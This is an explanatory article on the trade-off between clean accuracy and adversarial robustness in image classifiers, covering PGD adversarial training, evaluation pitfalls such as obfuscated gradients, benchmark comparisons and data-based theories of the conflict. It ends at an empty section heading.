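# The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in adversarial training, and whether it carries over to regression and forecasting

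## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two kinds of error

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the model get them wrong. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to increase the model's current error, and the model learns from the altered inputs. A model trained this way usually does worse on unaltered inputs than one trained normally. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that image classifiers lose an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered inputs, depending on the benchmark.

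The alterations can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

A linear model shows why very small changes to an input can change the output substantially. It multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who can shift every value by ε gives each shift the same sign as its weight, so that every shift raises the total. If the weights have average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, each shift adds only 0.0003 on average, but together they add 0.92. Random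 noise of the same size changes the total far less because its shifts mostly cancel out.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they want and what they may change. Research on image classifiers mostly assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely. This attacker tries to cause any wrong label and may change the input only up to a perturbation budget, written ε.

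A norm measures how large an alteration is. The two common ones differ in what they let the attacker do. Take an input of four values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80, 0.40), and two ways of altering it:

- Adding (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) changes everything a little. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single change, is 0.03. The ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares, is 0.06.
- Adding (0.06, 0, 0, 0) changes one value and leaves the rest alone. Both norms are 0.06.

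An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits the first alteration and forbids the second. An ℓ2 budget of 0.06 permits both.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are those that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted: 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 0.009 per value, less than a third of what the ℓ∞ budget allows. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

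These budgets are small enough that no change within them should alter the true label. They leave out many things a real attacker might do, such as rotating the picture or changing its colours. Resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position*, a paper on the field's slow progress, that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

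### Clean risk and robust risk

Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct answer, and ℓ a loss, meaning a rule that scores how bad a prediction is. The clean risk is the average loss on unaltered inputs:

E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The robust risk is the average loss when an attacker first replaces each input by the worst alteration δ within the budget:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, these two averages are the clean error and the robust error. An input then counts towards the robust error if any allowed alteration makes the model wrong. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are 100% minus the corresponding error.

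Neither formula requires class labels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the robust risk for an unspecified loss, which can be squared error. Suppose a model predicts f(x) = 2x, the input is 1, the true answer is 2.1, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.1. The clean loss is (2 − 2.1)² = 0.01. The attacker raises the loss most by lowering the input to 0.9, where the model predicts 1.8 and the loss is 0.09. For a model that predicts the path of a car, the loss can be the distance in metres between the predicted and true positions, either averaged over the path (average displacement error, ADE) or taken at its last point (final displacement error, FDE).

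The formula holds y fixed while x changes. This is harmless for a photograph of a cat, because the altered image still shows a cat. It needs more care when the output is a number, because the true answer may also change a little with the input.

Since the attacker may always choose to change nothing, a model's robust risk can never be lower than its clean risk. This gap within a single model follows from the definitions. The trade-off appears when comparing two models, if the one with lower robust risk has higher clean risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The normally trained network reached 99.2% clean accuracy and fell to 6.4% under a simple attack. The adversarially trained one had 98.8% clean accuracy, only 0.4 percentage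 points lower, and kept 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the loss was larger. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy reached only about 46%.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that make the robust risk as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

This is a min-max problem. The inner part attacks the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand the attack.

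Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs was already known, but finding the adversarial inputs took too much computation for practical use. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a faster attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to determine whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. It then moves every value by the full budget in that direction, in one step. Training half on clean digits and half on these attacked ones cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong. Clean error did not rise in this early experiment, and with the original network size it fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

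One step is too crude for larger budgets, though. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM learned to handle only its narrow set of alterations and had no resistance to a multi-step attack. The min-max formulation predates their paper. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Huang and colleagues and by Shaham and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues added a multi-step attack strong enough to make the inner maximization work, and their version became the standard one.

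That attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the budget was 8 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, with seven steps of size 2. For one image, the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget. A pixel value of 100 may begin anywhere from 92 to 108, say at 103.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, holding the weights fixed.
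3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Here 103 becomes 105.
4. Bring back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range. This is the "projection": if the value climbs on to 107 and then 109, it goes back to 108.
5. Repeat from the second step until the seven steps are done.

Each step is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Attacks used for testing run longer than those used for training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study on pictures of clothing, uses 20 steps and three random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

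This loop is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places, but at nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-following attacker can do, although it cannot rule out a rare, much higher peak.

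The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, treating each δ as fixed, and takes a step that lowers the loss. This ignores the fact that changing the weights would also change the attack. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the gradient is still correct if the loss is smooth and δ maximises it. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network and a seven-step attack, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

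Adversarial training takes more compute than normal training because each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, in addition to the pair needed for the weight update. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight pairs of passes instead of one.

### Why robustness needs strong tests

Researchers can't feasibly compute robust error exactly for networks of useful size, so they estimate it by attacking the model and counting its mistakes. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust on that input, since a better attack might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, with the same weights and limit on perturbation size.

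Misleading gradients weaken PGD far more than too few steps do. PGD follows the gradient, so if the gradient is zero or random, it can fail to find adversarial examples even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily this happens. Multiplying all of a classifier's class scores by 100 preserves their ranking, so its decisions and true robust error don't change. But the model now assigns practically all its probability to one class, which makes the usual training loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found roughly this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

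In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were broken, randomised, or lost in very deep computation. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients, which partly explains why research on the trade-off centres on it.

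Their paper also lists warning signs of misleading gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or a larger budget that does not make the attack succeed more often. These signs are useful, but a model that shows none of them can still have misleading gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

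The common minimum test today is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved forms of PGD, one looks for the smallest successful alteration, and one uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, nearly all were less robust than reported, 13 of them by over ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their AutoAttack results and excludes designs, such as randomised models, on which the test is unreliable.

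The exclusion is sensible. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier that had 88.9% clean accuracy and about 62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without any adversarial training. When they averaged the gradient over many random draws and replaced the component that was hiding it, robust accuracy fell to about 11%. Anyone who had trusted the first figure might have concluded that a classifier can be substantially robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Because a weak attack can make a method appear to escape the trade-off, strong attacks are most needed for testing methods reported to have low robust error and little loss of clean accuracy.

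Mistakes can also lead an evaluation to understate robustness. A bug in the first version of the same evaluation let the attack exceed its budget tenfold, which made the defence look even worse than it was. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a ranking of attack implementations meant to show which are reliable.

Researchers developed all these tools for classifiers, where an attack clearly succeeds if it changes the predicted label. A forecast has no label, so someone must decide how large a change in it counts as harm.

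The definitions don't settle whether there must be a trade-off, because they allow one model to have both the lowest clean risk and the lowest robust risk. The early MNIST result shows that adversarial training can even improve performance on clean data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether a robust classifier would be better in every respect except the extra computation and data it needs. Does lowering robust error necessarily raise clean error, and does the answer change when the output is a number or a path instead of a label?

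## How much accuracy adversarial training costs in image classification

The simplest way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy is to train the same network design twice on the same data, once normally and once adversarially. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) reports this comparison for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.17% to 82.45% and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 50.04%.

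The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the second network misclassifies 1,172 more of them than the first when the images are unaltered. Its clean error is three times as high. Under attack, it classifies 5,004 images correctly, while the first network classifies none correctly. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the second network is better only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the inputs. Few deployed classifiers are likely to face attacks at that rate, though a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

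### 186 robust models compared with ordinary ones

Papers on robust classifiers rarely report how accurate the same network is with normal training. Bunzel compiled VanillaBench in July 2026 to provide that figure for all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The models fall into four tracks, one of which uses CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The table gives the average accuracies and the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and four kinds of ordinary model.

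| Track | Models | Clean / robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same architecture | Same architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% / 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% / 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% / 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
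| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% / 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The measured accuracy gap can nearly double depending on which ordinary model the robust models are compared with. On ImageNet, the same robust models trail the best ordinary model (91.0% accuracy) by 17.9 points and the median one (82.6%) by 9.5. The best ordinary models are often larger or trained on more data, which widens the gap to them. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model published by the same year, to allow for general progress. This changed the gaps by barely a tenth of a point, because ordinary accuracy on these datasets levelled off early, with the CIFAR-10 record already at 99.4% in 2019.

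Of these gaps, the one between models with the same architecture comes closest to the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The larger gap is still the relevant one for someone choosing a classifier for a product, because they could deploy the best ordinary model instead.

### Weak points in the comparison

About half of Bunzel's architecture matches use a related network instead of the same one, because robust models often use very large networks with no published accuracy under ordinary training. For example, WideResNet-70-16, a common choice on the CIFAR datasets, is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

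The stand-in comparison seems to have gone wrong on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in has 95.34% accuracy, exactly the figure Bunzel lists for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is the safer figure, although it is based on only ten models.

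Other choices may make the loss of accuracy look too small. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinarily trained models from published papers and model collections, and for ImageNet deliberately used weights from the original training recipes even where improved ones exist. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks also had extra training data, which itself affects the gap. The pair from Waseda and colleagues avoids such mismatches, and its gap of 11.7 points is within the range of 2.2 to 15.8 that Bunzel found among exact matches on the same track.

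Some figure captions in the VanillaBench paper also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are consistent with results published elsewhere, so the captions are more likely to be wrong.

Bunzel counts two robust models that are more accurate than their matched ordinary networks, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses a stand-in for the matching ordinary network, and among the nine exact matches on that track, even the best robust model is 0.84 points behind its baseline. The ImageNet comparison is an exact match, but a newer training recipe could account for a difference that small. The count also omits a third model, which Bunzel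 elsewhere places 0.17 points above a stand-in baseline.

### Budget, norm and number of classes

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy less when the perturbation budget is smaller, and a small enough budget can even raise it. *RobustART* (2021) compared many network designs on ImageNet, including under adversarial training with a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one. It reports that this training raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them, but lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters.

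Transformers lose this advantage at the usual budget. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained three sizes of a transformer called XCiT normally and reached 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet. They estimate that adversarial training lowered these networks' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The average gap among exact matches is 7.9 points on the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 track and 4.0 on the ℓ2 track. This does not mean that ℓ2 robustness inherently sacrifices less accuracy, since the two budgets are far from equivalent and the tracks contain different models. Wu, Song and colleagues offer a closer comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), where they trained one transformer design, ViT-L/2, against each budget. Clean accuracy was 95.76% with the ℓ∞ budget and 97.00% with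 the ℓ2 budget.

The accuracy loss also seems to grow with the number of classes. With the same ℓ∞ budget, the gap among exact matches is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class, so the larger gap could come from either difference or both. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a gap of only 8.5 points, but with half the budget and far more training images.

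Percentage points also don't show how large the increase in error is relative to the ordinary model's error. By that measure, the increase is largest on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training adds 7.9 points to a typical matched network's 4% error, roughly tripling it. The error rises by about two-thirds on CIFAR-100, from 22% to 36%, and by half on ImageNet, from 17% to 25%.

### The most robust models

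The trade-off is hard to see when comparing robust models with one another, because the more robust ones tend to have higher clean accuracy too. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track average 93.7% clean accuracy, against 87.5% for the whole track. The four robust ImageNet classifiers used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern. The weakest, a ResNet-101, had 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, and the strongest, a large transformer called Swin-L, had 79.7% and 62.3%. Larger networks, more data and better training can raise both figures, even though adversarial training still lowers each network's clean accuracy.

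The loss in accuracy has also shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model at the time. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best ordinary model by then.

As of July 2026, the top models on all four RobustBench tracks used *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method applied after adversarial training. It keeps the trained weights and inserts a filter before each activation function, the step that makes a layer's output nonlinear. Within each channel, or feature map, the filter replaces values close to the channel's average with the average itself and leaves other values unchanged. Small deviations from the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

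| Track | Clean accuracy before → after | Robust accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

The gains come with almost no loss of clean accuracy only when the filter is narrow. When Amini and colleagues widened it to half a standard deviation on one ImageNet network, clean accuracy fell from 73.6% to 61.8%, and robust accuracy fell too.

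Part of the gain is also doubtful. The output is constant inside the filtered range, so the gradient is zero and PGD may fail for that reason alone. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that robustness also improved against gradient-free attacks and that an attack designed around the filter removed only a little of the gain. RobustBench invites outside researchers to test its entries with model-specific attacks, and MeanSparse is an obvious candidate for such testing.

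Published results now exceed those on the leaderboard, particularly on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy by training a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images. The robust accuracy is nearly nine points above the leaderboard's top entry. The clean accuracy is higher than that of the median ordinary model in VanillaBench, but seven points below the best. Measuring how much clean accuracy adversarial training sacrificed here would require training the same network normally on the same images.

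On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is slightly below that of the leaderboard's most robust model, but its clean accuracy is two points higher. Its clean accuracy is also higher than the best in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ track, which is 95.2%, from a model that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports nominally higher robust accuracy. It replaces the last layer of the adversarially trained network behind the MeanSparse record. The new layer assigns each image to the class whose typical features are closest to the image's own. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

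It is too early to call this a record. Wang used a reduced version of AutoAttack on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, which is larger than the 1.1-point lead over MeanSparse. The new layer also makes yes-or-no assignments that disrupt gradients. Wang addressed this by attacking smoother substitute models and then trying the resulting images on the real one, but these substitutes may not produce the strongest attack.

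Measured robust accuracy can vary surprisingly with the test sample. The Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues used, which Amini and colleagues also started from on ImageNet, had 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images and 59.6% in the leaderboard's test, which uses 5,000. That 2.7-point difference is as large as the improvement from MeanSparse.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Developers now build many classifiers by taking a network trained on a large, general collection of images and fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset. In the 2025 conference paper *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked accuracy and robustness during fine-tuning in 231 models, using seven methods that ranged from updating every weight to training only the final layer. None of the methods included adversarial training. The results therefore show how robustness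 changes when a model is trained only for accuracy, and don't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

Robustness first rose with accuracy, peaked early and then fell. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, most methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and ended near 10%. Robust accuracy was low even though the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of what is usual for CIFAR-10.

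The decline was slight on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pretraining data. It was much steeper on datasets of bird species and dog breeds, where the model must learn fine distinctions. Among the methods tested, updating only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds inside its layers, gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on the two CIFAR datasets. Compacter, which trains small modules inserted between the existing layers, did best on the three harder datasets.

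Li and colleagues think the model first adapts its existing general features, and later gains its last few points of accuracy from features that predict the label well but an attacker can easily change. They did not identify which features the models used, so their measurements fit this explanation but do not test it directly. If this explanation is right, the conflict between accuracy and robustness begins in the data, before any adversarial training.

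## Explanations that place the conflict in the data

If an attacker can easily change some of the patterns that predict a label, a classifier cannot both use those patterns and be robust. More training data or a better network would not remove this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple distribution they constructed. Their proof covers every possible classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

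### A distribution with a built-in trade-off

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature does so only 51.2% of the time, because its mean is just 0.03 from zero while its standard deviation is 1. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average is then typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is almost always right.

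Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.06. For an example with y = +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the average is then almost always wrong. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, which is one unit away from zero.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
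| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. If ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p).

The proof works because the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. After the attack, an example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 has weak features with mean −0.03, so it is indistinguishable from an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature has the wrong sign. The classifier must treat the two alike, so it can be right about only one of them.

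Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p), which is at least the accuracy under attack because p is at least one half. The clean error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p), and a better attack could only lower that accuracy.

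For example, if p = 0.95, about 500 of 10,000 test examples have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 mistakes. It is most robust if all 100 fall among those 500 examples, so that A = 0 and B = 20%. Under attack, it then classifies 20% of the other 9,500 examples correctly, or 1,900, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. By the same formula, robust accuracy can be at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and at most 95% when clean accuracy is 95%, which a classifier achieves by using the strong feature alone.

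The trade-off depends on noise in the strong feature. Without that noise (p = 1), the feature would give perfect clean and robust accuracy.

Adversarial training has much the same effect in this model as in practice. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained on slightly more informative weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d is 10,000). With normal training, its clean accuracy is over 99% and its robust accuracy is under 1%. Adversarial training makes it ignore the weak features, so clean and robust accuracy are both 95%.

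Their experiments on real images fit the model fairly well. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, the normally trained one gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Adversarial training also raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, but lowered it with the whole dataset. If a shortage of data were the only cause of the trade-off, the loss of accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows.

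The absence of clean images from adversarial training explains only part of the loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 92.2% after normal training and 79.6% after adversarial training. Training on half clean and half attacked images raised it to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this idea to real image datasets. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

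E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker pushes the feature the wrong way:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under attack. In the numerical example above, an attack lowers the strong feature's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.84, but changes that of the rescaled average of the weak features from 0.95 to −0.95. Normal training does not favor the strong feature, because it rewards only the correlation measured without an attack.

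Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering the training data. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The new images should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. A network trained normally on them had good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the ordinary test set, although its training included no adversarial examples. When they built the dataset with a normally trained network instead, a classifier trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness.

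In another experiment, they kept the non-robust features and made the others useless for predicting the labels. For example, they would imperceptibly alter a picture of a dog until a normal classifier labelled it "cat", then add it to the training set as a cat. Because they chose the new labels at random, the labels had almost no relation to what a person sees in the pictures. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, so those alterations contain patterns that predict the class.

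This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist in ordinary image data and that normal training uses them. It would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both networks learn the same non-robust features. But it doesn't prove that a classifier needs these features to be accurate. They are enough for good accuracy on their own, but the robust features could be enough too. A trade-off follows only if the robust features contain less information about the label, as in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, where the robust feature x₁ disagrees with the label 5% of the time.

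Some adversarial examples seem to have a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of network weights. Removing these blind spots shouldn't reduce clean accuracy, because they contain no information about the label.

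### Are real images like this?

The data cannot cause a conflict if the best possible predictor gives the same output for every allowed alteration of an input. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that such a predictor has both the lowest clean error and the lowest robust error, so normal and adversarial training would both arrive at it with unlimited data. With limited data they may still differ, for instance if training prefers the solution with the smallest weights. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the condition, because its most accurate classifier changes its output under some allowed alterations.

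Changes to a photograph within the usual perturbation budgets hardly affect what a person sees, so people appear to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile patterns that networks use. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when they have to give them up. Human vision is therefore good evidence that high accuracy and robustness are compatible on ordinary photographs, but weak evidence about the last few percentage points of accuracy, where much of the measured trade-off lies.

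Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the condition on images by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. If that distance is always more than twice the attack budget, no point is within the budget of images from two different classes. The table gives the smallest distances they found. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

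| Dataset | Twice the usual budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exceed 2ε in every dataset once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In MNIST, they would exceed 2ε even with the ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

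Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated in this way, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each input the label of the closest class, where a class includes all its possible images. An unaltered CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and, if the measured minimum holds generally, at least 0.212 from every other. An attack of size 0.031 can change each distance by at most 0.031, so the altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, and its label stays the same. The distances that the classifier compares change gradually as the input changes. This property is called local Lipschitzness, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a goal for training.

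They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the normal distributions in that model overlap, so its classes are not separated. They add that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, whereas usual image budgets are small compared with the distance between classes.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion goes further than their measurements allow, because they measured finite sets of images, while their theorem is about all images that could occur. In high dimensions, samples from overlapping distributions also look well separated. If we drew 50,000 examples, as many as CIFAR-10 has for training, from the numerical version of the Tsipras model, with its 10,000 noisy features, every pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over sixty times the budget of 0.06, a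 far wider margin than CIFAR-10 has, yet the trade-off in that model is provably unavoidable.

The measurements show that the benchmark images do not make high clean and robust accuracy impossible. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network even achieved both on its training images, with 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy, but it reached only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test set. They blame current training methods for not generalising well enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. Both explanations are compatible with the evidence on non-robust features, since those features may be much easier to learn from a limited number of images.

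Uncertain labels also limit how separated the classes can be. SVHN contains one picture more than once with different labels, so no classifier can be right about every copy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) examines this limit in terms of the Bayes error, the error rate that remains even for the best possible classifier. Requiring robustness makes the problem worse, because the classifier must then be right throughout a neighbourhood, which is impossible if the correct label varies inside it. Uncertain labels are rare in curated benchmarks but are likely to be much more common in tasks such as medical diagnosis.

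### A possible flaw in the definition of robust error

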